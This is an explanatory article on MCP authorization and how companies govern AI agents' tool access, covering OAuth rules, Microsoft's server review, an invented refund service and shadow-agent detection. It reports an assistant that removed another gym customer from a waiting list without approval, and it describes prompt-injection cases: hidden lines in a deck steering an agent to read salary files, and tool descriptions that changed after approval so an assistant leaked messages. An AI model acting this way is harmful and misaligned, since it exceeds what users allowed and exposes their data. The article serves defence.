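The first version of MCP, dated 5 November 2024, had no access rules. People then downloaded MCP servers and ran them locally, according to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*. A local server already has its user's access to the machine, so a login would have added little. That changed when companies began to host servers for many users.

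The 26 March 2025 version of MCP added the protocol's first authorization framework, based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). However, it required clients to look for the sign-in details at the MCP server's own address, so in practice each MCP server also had to issue tokens. Den Delimarsky, now a lead maintainer of the protocol, objected in *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec* (den.dev) that developers, most of whom aren't security experts, had to write parts of OAuth from scratch.

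Parecki (2025), in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*, proposed that an authorisation server sign users in and issue tokens, and that the MCP server only check those tokens. A company could then keep its existing login. PayPal had already built something similar, an authorisation server for MCP that sends users to PayPal's ordinary sign-in page instead of having its own. Parecki works on identity standards at Okta, which sells sign-in systems, but separating the two servers is normal OAuth practice.

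MCP adopted it in its 18 June 2025 version. That version also required clients to specify which server a token is for, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens they could use elsewhere (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

MCP also needs a way to identify the AI applications that call servers. Users can connect any application to any server, so developers can't register every pairing in advance. An older method, Dynamic Client Registration, lets an application register itself at a public address, which leaves no record of who made it. On 25 November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended Client ID Metadata Documents instead. The application's ID is a web address where its maker publishes a description of it. Only someone who controls the domain can publish there, which gives some evidence of who the maker is. An application on a user's own computer can still pass itself off as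 another one, so the sign-in page has to show users where it will send them afterwards.

The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, formally deprecates Dynamic Client Registration. It also addresses mix-up attacks, in which an assistant uses two authorisation servers and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker tries to make the assistant send them a sign-in code issued by the honest server. Clients must now check that the issuer named in a sign-in response (the `iss` value) is the server they expected, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

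The `iss` check still has a gap, because authorisation servers should send the value but don't have to. If a server neither sends `iss` nor advertises that it does, the client continues without the check. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, advises companies to validate `iss` before validation becomes mandatory, but clients must already validate it whenever it is present. The maintainers expect a later version to require servers to send it.

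### One connection from refusal to result

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a desktop assistant whose user asks for the third-quarter board deck. The deck is in the company's file store, an MCP server that the assistant has never used. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the connection works like this:

1. The client sends its request without a token. The file store refuses it with error 401 and returns the address of a metadata file, usually with the scope the client needs, such as `files:read`.
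2. The client downloads the file, which names the authorisation server that the file store trusts. It then fetches that server's metadata to find the sign-in page.
3. The client opens the page in the user's browser. Its request identifies the application, names the file store as the only place where it will use the token, and includes a fingerprint of a secret that the client has just generated.
4. The user signs in and approves the request. The authorisation server sends a temporary code back through the browser.
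5. The client checks the issuer, then exchanges the code and the original secret for a token. Someone who intercepted the code couldn't use it without the secret.
6. The client repeats its first request with the token attached, and the file store returns the deck.

Many authorisation servers issue tokens that the receiving server can read. An invented one for this file store might contain:

```json
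{
  "iss": "https://login.alder.example",
  "aud": "https://files.alder.example/mcp",
  "sub": "user-4471",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

The token's fields give its issuer, the server it is for (its audience), the user, the permitted operations and the expiry time. A digital signature stops anyone from altering them undetected. The client attaches the token to every request, and the file store has to validate it every time.

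If the assistant later tries to change a file, the file store should return error 403 and name the missing scope. The client can then request a token with broader permissions, which the user may have to approve. This is meant to keep initial permissions small, but they accumulate because the standard tells the client to request the new scope together with all the earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose any. A user who approves one edit in the morning may therefore have an assistant that can edit files all afternoon. Revoking each permission after use, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests, would require an additional mechanism.

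The sign-in sequence also gives attackers a new opening. In steps 1 and 2, the client downloads files from addresses that an unknown server supplies. A malicious server could supply an internal address, such as the one where a cloud machine gets its credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients refuse private addresses and check redirects. Client ID Metadata Documents expose authorisation servers to the same attack, because the authorisation server fetches a page from an address that an unknown application supplies.

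### Why a token should work at only one server

Suppose a company's file store and a small note-taking service both accept tokens from the same authorisation server. If neither checks the audience, whoever runs the note-taking service can use a token that an employee's assistant sent there to read the employee's files. If the file store does check, it rejects the token because the `aud` field names the note-taking service.

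A server also must not forward a client's token to another API. For example, the file store may keep its documents with a separate storage company. If it passed on the user's token, the storage company's logs could attribute the request to the wrong party, and the file store's limits on its callers might not apply there. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the file store must get its own token for the storage company. Salesforce and Asana apply a related principle by blocking MCP tokens from their ordinary APIs.

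Developers found this rule hard to follow. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) complained that the June 2025 version forbade forwarding a token but offered no standard way to get the second one, so even official servers fell short. The standard lets the server act as an OAuth client to the other API, but it leaves most of the work to the developer, who has to store a separate credential for each user or use one powerful credential for everybody. A shared credential is easier, but the vendor's own code then has to keep customers' data apart.

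Attackers can also exploit the process of getting a separate token. Suppose an MCP server connects users to another company's calendar service and identifies itself there with one fixed ID. After a user approves the connection, the calendar service leaves a cookie in their browser so it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker registers their own application with the MCP server and sends the user a link that starts a new sign-in. The calendar service finds the cookie and skips its consent page, and the MCP server sends the resulting code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. The standard therefore requires such a server to show its own consent page for each new application before sending the user to the calendar service.

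Audience checks work only if the authorisation server supports them and developers implement them. WorkOS (2026) says the check is still widely omitted, as is the client's request for a token limited to a single server. The company gives no figures, and it benefits from this claim because it sells sign-in software. But the login flaws that Zhou and colleagues found make the claim plausible.

### How an employer can decide for everyone

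Ordinarily, each employee approves each server. A company with 1,000 employees and ten servers could need 10,000 approvals, and its security team would have no single place to set a policy or see who approved what. An employee might also sign in to a work tool with a personal account. When someone leaves, the company has to cut off their access one service at a time.

An optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization lets the company's identity provider, the system employees use to sign in to their work applications, decide who may call a server. Okta calls the underlying technology Cross App Access, and Anthropic calls the feature auto-connect in Claude. The extension became part of MCP with the November 2025 release, according to Okta's *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security*, and the MCP project declared it stable in June 2026.

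An administrator chooses which groups of employees may use which servers through which applications. When an employee signs in to Claude, the identity provider issues a signed statement that the employee may reach a particular server through Claude. Claude sends the statement to the server's authorisation server, which checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the statement has been used before. The authorisation server then returns an ordinary token, without the employee seeing a consent page.

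Support among identity providers is still narrow. Okta was the first to support the extension, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth* still directs developers to an Okta account to test statements from an identity provider. Two client applications, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, support the extension. The first servers to support it came from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase, and WorkOS reports that Claude's general release added Datadog, Notion and Slack. The format of the signed statement was still a draft internet standard in July, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body for agent standards.

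Companies without Okta can try a beta in which Claude issues the statement itself. That statement confirms that someone belongs to the company's Claude organisation but doesn't list their groups. The receiving service has to find the user by email address. Anthropic warns services to accept only addresses or domains they have verified, because anyone who runs an identity provider can put any address in a statement. ServiceNow's flaw came from a similar reliance on email addresses.

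Removing an employee centrally doesn't end their access at once, because tokens the service has already issued work until they expire. The delay hardly matters if tokens last an hour, but year-long tokens, like Salesforce's default, would undo much of the benefit of central removal.

Central control keeps out unapproved servers, but it can also increase what each agent can reach. Under the ordinary sequence, an agent can't use the design tool unless its employee connects it. With the extension, a new employee's assistant may have access to every permitted server on the first day. Tools from different servers can combine into attack paths, so administrators have to decide which servers an agent may use together as well as which ones are safe. The company also needs a process for approving servers.

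### What else changed in July 2026

Earlier versions of MCP kept a session, a record that linked a client's requests. Either every request had to reach the machine that held the record, or the operator had to share the records between machines. Removing sessions lets any copy of the server answer any request. According to the maintainers, developers had asked for this change more than almost any other. Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* gives the same reason for it, as the company wanted MCP to handle millions of simultaneous queries.

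Some tasks, such as filling a shopping basket, still need data to carry over between calls. The server now creates a handle, a label such as `basket-7f3k`, and the model includes it in each later call. The maintainers prefer this to a hidden session because the model can read the handle and pass it from one tool to another.

A server can also interrupt a call to request input, such as confirmation. It returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the call with the answer. Supabase plans to use this before its tools run a query that would delete data. This would help protect against mistakes like the one at PocketOS, provided the application puts the question to a person.

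An extension called MCP Apps lets servers supply interface elements, such as a form or a chart, as web page code that the AI application displays in an isolated frame. MCP's maintainers have promised to keep any deprecated feature for at least twelve months. This gives developers time to adapt, but it means Dynamic Client Registration can stay in the standard until at least July 2027 despite its known weaknesses.

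### Kale's criticism

Nik Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, argues that this version moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the devices where AI applications run. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) describes three new risks.

Kale is most concerned about handles. A session ID travelled outside the conversation, but a handle is part of the text the model reads, so planted instructions could make an agent reveal it. He says anyone who has the handle then has a working credential.

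That is true only of a badly built server. The protocol's security guidance forbids servers to treat a handle as proof of identity. It recommends storing each handle under the user's verified ID, so that `basket-7f3k` belongs to one person and the server rejects it from anyone else. Kale's headline is therefore too strong, but the guidance supports his broader argument, because each developer has to write this check. The check also does not stop planted text from making the user's own agent misuse the handle.

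Kale's second risk is stored cross-site scripting, an old web attack. An attacker uses an MCP tool to save a malicious script, perhaps in the title of a task, and the script runs when a colleague's AI application displays that task in an MCP App. The isolated frame should contain the script, but Kale points out that the application around the frame may have access to source code, a terminal and other MCP servers, so an escape would do more damage than on an ordinary web page.

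Kale expects network security tools to miss attacks that begin inside the AI application. A gateway can check the tool name in each request's header, but the name of a general tool like AWS's `call_aws` doesn't identify the operation. A server's developer can now mark inputs so that they appear in headers too. If Salesforce did this for the HTTP method in its Dispatch tool, a gateway could block deletions without reading the rest of the request.

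Removing sessions took away less protection than Kale implies. A session showed that requests came from the same connection, but not who sent them, and Nwodo and Garg (2026) note that not every system used sessions to establish identity. Some developers did rely on them, for instance by checking the user once at the start. When those developers upgrade, they have to check the user on every request, or later requests may go through unchecked.

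### What a valid token cannot show

Suppose someone has planted a hidden line of instructions in the board deck. The assistant has a token with the scope `files:read`, and its user is allowed to open both the deck and a salary file.

| Call to the file store | Why it happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the third-quarter deck | The user asked for it | Allowed |
| Read last year's deck | The model misunderstood the user | Allowed |
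| Read the salary file | The hidden line told the model to | Allowed |
| Delete the deck | The hidden line told the model to | Refused, though the client may ask the user for wider permission |
| Read the deck with a token for another server | An attacker stole the token | Refused |

The file store can't distinguish between the three allowed calls, because each has a valid token for the right server, from a user allowed to read the file. The user consented once, at sign-in, and the assistant may make hundreds of calls afterwards. Dissanayaka writes that OAuth shows that the grant is valid, but "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it."

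Narrower scopes would reduce the damage. If the token covered only board documents, the file store would refuse to return the salary file. But if a planted line led the agent to request another board document, the store would still return it, because that request would also be within the token's scope.

The refused deletion still carries some risk, because the client may respond by opening a page where the user can allow the assistant to edit and delete files. If the user is doing other work with the same assistant, the request may seem reasonable, and the page doesn't show that a line in the deck prompted it. A confirmation that names the action, such as "Delete the third-quarter board deck?", gives the user a much better chance of noticing that something is wrong. The MCP server usually can't judge whether the user intended the call, because it doesn't see the conversation and so can't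 compare the call with what the user asked for.

### Why older servers lag behind the rules

A server built in early 2025 may lack the audience check even if its developer followed every rule of the time. The developer doesn't have to update it, because clients and servers can keep using earlier versions. New servers can also be outdated from the start because, according to WorkOS, most published guides didn't reflect the deprecation of Dynamic Client Registration as of September.

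The libraries for four major programming languages supported the July version on its first day, but updating a server that relied on session IDs also requires new code. Several protections require two or three parties to act. For example, a client can ask for a token that works at only one server, but the authorisation server has to issue it that way and the MCP server has to check it. A different company may run each of the three.

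Missing checks are also easy to overlook, because a server that accepts tokens meant for other services still works normally for its legitimate users. Before connecting agents to a server, a company can test whether it makes this check by sending it a valid token that the server's own authorisation server issued for a different service. A correctly built server will reject the token with a 401 error.

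## How Microsoft governs agent tools inside the company

A token can show that an employee may call a server, but the company still has to decide which servers its agents should use. In February 2026, Microsoft described how it makes that decision for its own staff, whose Copilot agents reach internal tools and data through MCP. The account comes from its IT and security departments and mentions several products that Microsoft sells. It covers most of a server's life, from the first review to an emergency shutdown.

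### Four layers of risk

Microsoft sorts what can go wrong into four layers:

| Layer | What it includes | What can go wrong | What Microsoft watches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications and agents | The programs staff use and the MCP clients inside them | A tool does something other than what it advertises, or its description changes after approval | Unexpected tool descriptions, and edits to critical resources without consent |
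| AI platform | Models and the software that runs them | An update changes a model's behaviour, or text from a tool steers it | Changes in output after an update, and signs of injected instructions |
| Data | Business records, files and passwords | An agent sends an outside server too much of the conversation, or holds a token that permits too much | The size and sensitivity of what agents send, and each token's lifetime, scopes and audience |
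| Infrastructure | Computers and networks | A local server can read the whole machine, or a hosted one can contact any address | Hosted servers outside the gateway, failed logins and bursts of traffic |

One attack can involve several layers. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), advice from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an assistant to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions made the assistant leak the user's messages. The server showed harmless descriptions at installation and switched to hostile ones after its second use, so a company that checked it only at installation would have approved it.

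### How a server gets approved

The team that owns a server first declares what its tools do, which data they access, how callers sign in, where the server runs and who responds when it fails. Reviewers check the server's files against this declaration, which Microsoft calls a contract. They also look for passwords in the code, outdated components and actions that change something without asking the user. The team must supply a software bill of materials, which lists every component in the program.

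Reviewers then connect to the server as an agent would. They save a copy of its tool descriptions, try prompt injections, and confirm that destructive tools require consent and that the server can contact only approved addresses. The server enters the catalogue once it has passed security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews and someone is on call for it.

Staff who build agents choose from this catalogue. In Copilot Studio, they can use trusted servers made by Microsoft straight away. Riskier connections require a separate environment and further review. In Microsoft's example, a support team picked an approved connector for case histories and had a first version working before lunch. Someone who connects to an unapproved server gets a message explaining how to register it.

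### What happens on each call

Calls to hosted servers go through a gateway. Microsoft promises "no direct calls and no blind spots", but elsewhere in the same account it only recommends that hosted servers sit behind the gateway. Servers on an employee's own machine don't use the gateway. Microsoft runs them in containers, which are isolated environments with limited access to files and the network.

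When an agent connects, the AI application also compares the tool descriptions with the approved copy and blocks the call if they differ. The agent can call only tools on a permitted list, even if the model chooses another. By default, the application asks the user before it writes, deletes or changes a configuration. It sends outside servers only the information a task needs, never the whole conversation.

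If something looks wrong, security staff can block a server's destructive tools while leaving its read-only tools working, or slow down a single client. In an emergency, switches at both the gateway and the application can cut the server off completely, and staff rehearse using them. Microsoft also removes stale catalogue entries, but it doesn't describe how to retire a server permanently, including what happens to the credentials it used.

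### Which parts are still plans

Several important controls in Microsoft's account are still goals, although much of the account is in the present tense. Microsoft is "working toward" logging every tool call from start to finish, and it is also still working towards detecting unknown servers automatically. The planned inventory would combine signals from staff computers, code repositories, programming tools, the gateway and low-code platforms. When it found an unknown server, it would create a draft entry, notify the likely owner and block direct calls until the server passed review.

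Microsoft reports faster reviews, fewer unapproved servers, more reuse and quicker responses to incidents, but it gives no figures for these or for how many servers it has reviewed or refused. The claim about unapproved servers is the hardest to assess, because Microsoft hasn't finished the detection needed to count them. Microsoft also hopes to shorten repeat reviews so that changes to tools take "minutes, not days", which suggests that some currently wait for days.

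The design is therefore a better guide for other companies than the reported results.

### An invented example: publishing a refund service

A hypothetical online shop has an internal refund API with twelve operations. Its support manager wants agents to help with refund requests and asks for an MCP server. Marta, who runs the API, becomes the server's owner, which means she will approve changes to it, answer its alerts and eventually retire it.

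She starts from what the support team needs to do and publishes four operations:

| Operation | Marta's decision | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order's past refunds | Publish for reading | Orders the employee may open |
| Check whether an order qualifies | Publish for reading | Orders the employee may open |
| Prepare a refund | Publish for writing | The original card, and no more than the customer paid |
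| Issue a prepared refund | Publish for writing | Only after a person approves it |
| Refund many orders at once | Leave out | |
| Change the card that receives a refund | Leave out | |
| Six accounting operations | Leave out | |

Marta puts the reading and writing tools on separate servers, so staff who only answer questions never connect to the writing server. Each token lasts an hour and works at one server. The shop's identity provider could decide which employees get tokens. Each server has its own credential for the refund API, limited to that server's two operations. An attacker who took over the writing server couldn't use its credential to issue a bulk refund.

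The shop has 25 support staff, and Marta lets each person's agent refund up to £400 a day. Together, the agents could refund £10,000 a day. Refunds normally total about £5,000 a day, so she adds a shared daily limit of £6,000. The refund API enforces both limits, because a model can ignore a limit that appears only in a tool's description.

Money sent to a customer's card is hard to get back, so an employee has to approve each refund. The agent prepares a draft, and the refund service shows the employee a page with the order, the amount and the card. The tool that issues refunds works only if the service has recorded an approval for that exact draft. On Railway's local server, by contrast, the model could set the confirmation itself. Marta also holds approved refunds for an hour before paying them, similar to how Railway now delays deletions.

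Each request carries one reference number through the AI application, the gateway, the server and the API. The logs record the employee, the application, the tool, its inputs, the approver and the result, with card numbers masked. If a customer disputes a refund, Marta can use the reference number to find every step.

Six months later, a developer changes "Prepare a refund for one order" to "Prepare refunds for one or more orders" and adds a list of orders to the tool's inputs. The gateway compares the new description and inputs with the approved ones and blocks the writing server, but reading still works. Marta rejects the change because it would bring back the bulk refunds she left out.

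A comparison of descriptions would have missed a developer raising the daily limit from £400 to £4,000 in the code, because the tool's description would have stayed the same. The shop therefore also needs a review whenever someone changes the code behind a tool that can write data. It has less control over an outside vendor's server, whose code can change without notice. The NSA warns that such changes can give a trusted server access to sensitive resources without a new review.

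When the shop moves to another payment company, Marta retires the servers in this order:

1. She blocks calls at the gateway.
2. She revokes the tokens and the servers' own credentials.
3. She removes the servers from the catalogue and from the agents' settings.
4. She shuts the servers down but keeps their web address registered.

If she had removed only the catalogue entries, agents that had saved the address could have kept calling it. Keeping the address registered avoids the expired-domain risk that OX Security found. She keeps the logs for as long as customers can dispute refunds.

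### Testing what a server can do

Reviewers can't read every line of every server, so they need tools to check the owner's declaration. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, March 2026) presents one that combines a static scan with a dynamic test. The static scan searches Python code and tool descriptions for words and patterns that suggest a risky ability, such as writing files or running commands. The dynamic test runs the server in an isolated container, sends it hostile inputs and records which files, programs and network connections it uses.

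The team tried both on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static scan flagged both Python servers but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it couldn't analyse. The dynamic test flagged all nine. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to planted instructions. The score probably reflects what the servers had in common when they ran much more than their individual flaws.

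Huang and colleagues also scanned 491 samples from a collection of poisoned tool descriptions and flagged 367, or 74.7%. Their claim of 100% detection applies only to samples containing a pattern the scanner looks for. They suggest automatically blocking new code when its risk is critical, but this rule would have blocked none of the samples, which were all rated low or medium risk.

The researchers tested no harmless servers, so the false alarm rate is unknown. A program that flagged every server would also have scored nine out of nine. The tool also can't show whether an ability is excessive, because that depends on the server's job. For example, it might report the expected connection to the refund API on Marta's writing server. It has no category for paying out money. The tool is most useful for finding differences between what a server declares and what it does, such as a reading server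 that starts writing files.

### Finding agents and servers that nobody registered

An approval process covers only what people submit to it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developers' machines, about half of which had at least one MCP server. Some of these servers were missing from the company's inventory.

In November 2026, the two published Agent Detector, a free program that looks for unapproved agents on Windows computers. Once an hour, it checks which programs are connected to a known AI service and whether they have also started a command shell. It identifies the service by its network address or from the DNS cache, Windows' temporary record of recent name lookups. It also checks installed software, settings and traces of past use, but it doesn't read prompts or conversations.

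The identity of the service matters because many ordinary programs behave like agents. A script that downloads packages and runs commands looks much like one that consults a model and runs commands. Canale and Soulis tested 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads five times on one laptop. Agent Detector found all 12 agents in at least three of the five runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. Two simpler rules based only on behaviour each flagged four of the nine harmless workloads.

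A company should expect worse results than these, because the pair had corrected the program after it failed some of the same tests, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. They also scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that connected only intermittently, and found it 15 times. With four large AI services, the program could no longer identify an open connection within five minutes, because the name had left the DNS cache. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent. The program also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux environment on the same computer, and one that reached its model through an unknown relay.

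Agent Detector can also miss MCP servers because it reads the settings in a user's profile, such as `~/.cursor/mcp.json`, but not files inside a project, such as `.mcp.json` or `.vscode/mcp.json`. If a developer at Marta's shop adds an unapproved refund server to a project's file, every colleague who copies the project gets the entry, and Agent Detector reads none of the copies. It may detect a local server while that server is running, but a hosted server starts no process on the laptop. The shop would have to search for these files in its code repositories, which are one of the sources Microsoft plans to use.

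Canale and Soulis argue that finding unapproved tools will become more urgent as agents build more of them. In their model, the number of unapproved tools, X, changes each month like this:

`X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X + ρ × A`

Here δ is the share of tools the company retires or abandons, φ is the share that are themselves agents, and σ is how many new tools each of those agents creates. A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and ρ is how many tools each of them creates. If σφ is larger than δ, the total grows exponentially. The pair illustrate this with a σφ of 0.10, so the existing stock still grows by 5% a month if the company retires 5% a month. If it retires 15%, the total levels off at ten tools per employee. The model can't predict any company's growth, because the pair chose these values for illustration and know of no measurement of σ, but it does show why a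 company needs to retire tools as well as approve them.

### What the official guidance asks for

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the NSA and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains the full text. Later that month, the NSA published its separate advice on MCP. Microsoft's programme predates both but covers many of the same points:

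| What the agencies recommend | Microsoft's practice |
|---|---|
| Allow only approved tools and versions, and recheck them regularly | A catalogue of reviewed servers, with new review when a tool's description changes |
| Give every agent its own identity and deny access to unregistered agents | Short-lived, limited tokens, but no stated rule that every agent has its own identity |
| Require a person's approval for high-impact actions | Consent by default before writing, deleting or changing settings |
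| Log every tool call with its inputs and the identities involved | Partly a goal |
| Scan the network for unauthorised MCP servers | Automatic detection is a goal |
| Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Agents may use business data and high-impact tools after review |

The last row shows the largest disagreement. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to keep agents away from sensitive work until standards mature, while Microsoft relies on review and controls to make some of that work acceptable. One of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios resembles Marta's shop. An agent that sorts support tickets relies on old permission checks and uses a scheduling tool with too much access. An attacker who takes over that tool reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Letting Marta's agents look up and prepare refunds would fit the agencies' guidance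 fairly easily, but letting them issue payments would be hard to reconcile with it.

The agencies also insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited an ABC News report of an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. Its user had wanted the booking but hadn't approved the method. A required confirmation would have given the user a chance to stop the assistant, and the gym could have protected all its customers by blocking one customer's agent from changing another's place.

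Advice from NIST, the US standards institute, is less finished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a possible project in February. NIST has since published a summary of the comments but is still asking for more, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the term that US agencies must now use for AI. A second project will adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October, the versions for single agents and groups of agents are still proposals. NIST has said organisations may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

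The joint guidance also points readers to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, including a top ten for agentic applications. Reviewers can check these lists for threats they have missed.

All of this is advice, which a private company can decline unless a contract or regulator requires it, but the law on monitoring staff is binding. Canale and Soulis explain that under European data protection law, an employer that runs a program like theirs needs a legal basis and may collect only what is necessary. In France, it must also tell employees beforehand, and a company with at least 50 staff must consult its works council. A French company can therefore choose whether to follow the NSA's advice to scan for MCP servers, but it must follow these rules if it installs a detector on staff laptops.

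### What the controls cost

The first drawback is delay, because a new server at Microsoft has to pass three kinds of review and a changed tool may have to wait for review again. Microsoft tries to reduce the work with templates and a ten-minute check that developers can run themselves. The support team with the case histories found that reusing an approved server saves even more time. A company could also review a server that only reads public data more lightly than one that moves money, and keep a server's reading tools available while reviewing a change to its writing tools.

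Approvals also take time, and people stop reading the requests when there are too many. Marta's shop handles about 200 refunds a day. At 30 seconds each, approving them takes 100 minutes of staff time. If three-quarters are for less than £20 and the shop stops requiring approval for those, the time falls to 25 minutes, and employees may look more carefully at the other 50. But an attacker could then steer an agent into issuing many £19 refunds, or splitting a large refund into small ones. The shop would need a limit for each order and customer, and a separate daily limit on refunds issued without approval.

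Warnings can cause the same fatigue. Agent Detector repeats its notice every hour while the unapproved agent remains, even after the user has acknowledged the notice. Canale and Soulis recognise this problem and suggest measuring how often the notice should return.

A gateway gives the security team one place to set rules, but one fault there can affect every agent. An outage can stop all their work, and a mistaken rule can open every server at once. An attacker who controls the gateway may be able to collect the tokens that pass through it. The joint guidance warns against depending on a single security mechanism, and the NSA advises caution with proxies that inspect MCP traffic because the technology is immature. Gateways have checked tokens and limited requests for much longer than they have tried to spot hostile instructions in text. Marta's refund API still checks each employee's permissions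 and the spending limits, so a mistaken gateway rule can't remove those checks. If the gateway goes down, the shop should let refunds wait or have staff issue them by hand rather than let agents connect directly.

Slow or strict approval can also lead staff to avoid the process. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Canale and Soulis expect blocking to push agents onto personal devices or other places the company can't observe, so they designed their program to inform users. Microsoft similarly sends a message to people who connect an unapproved server, although it also plans to block the server.

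A notice may be enough for an agent that summarises public web pages, but not for one that can pay refunds. The company can enforce its rules on refund agents at the internal API. If Marta's refund API accepts agents' requests only from the approved servers, a developer who builds an unapproved server can't issue refunds with it. This works only if the developer has no other credential for the API, such as a stored token like the one at PocketOS.
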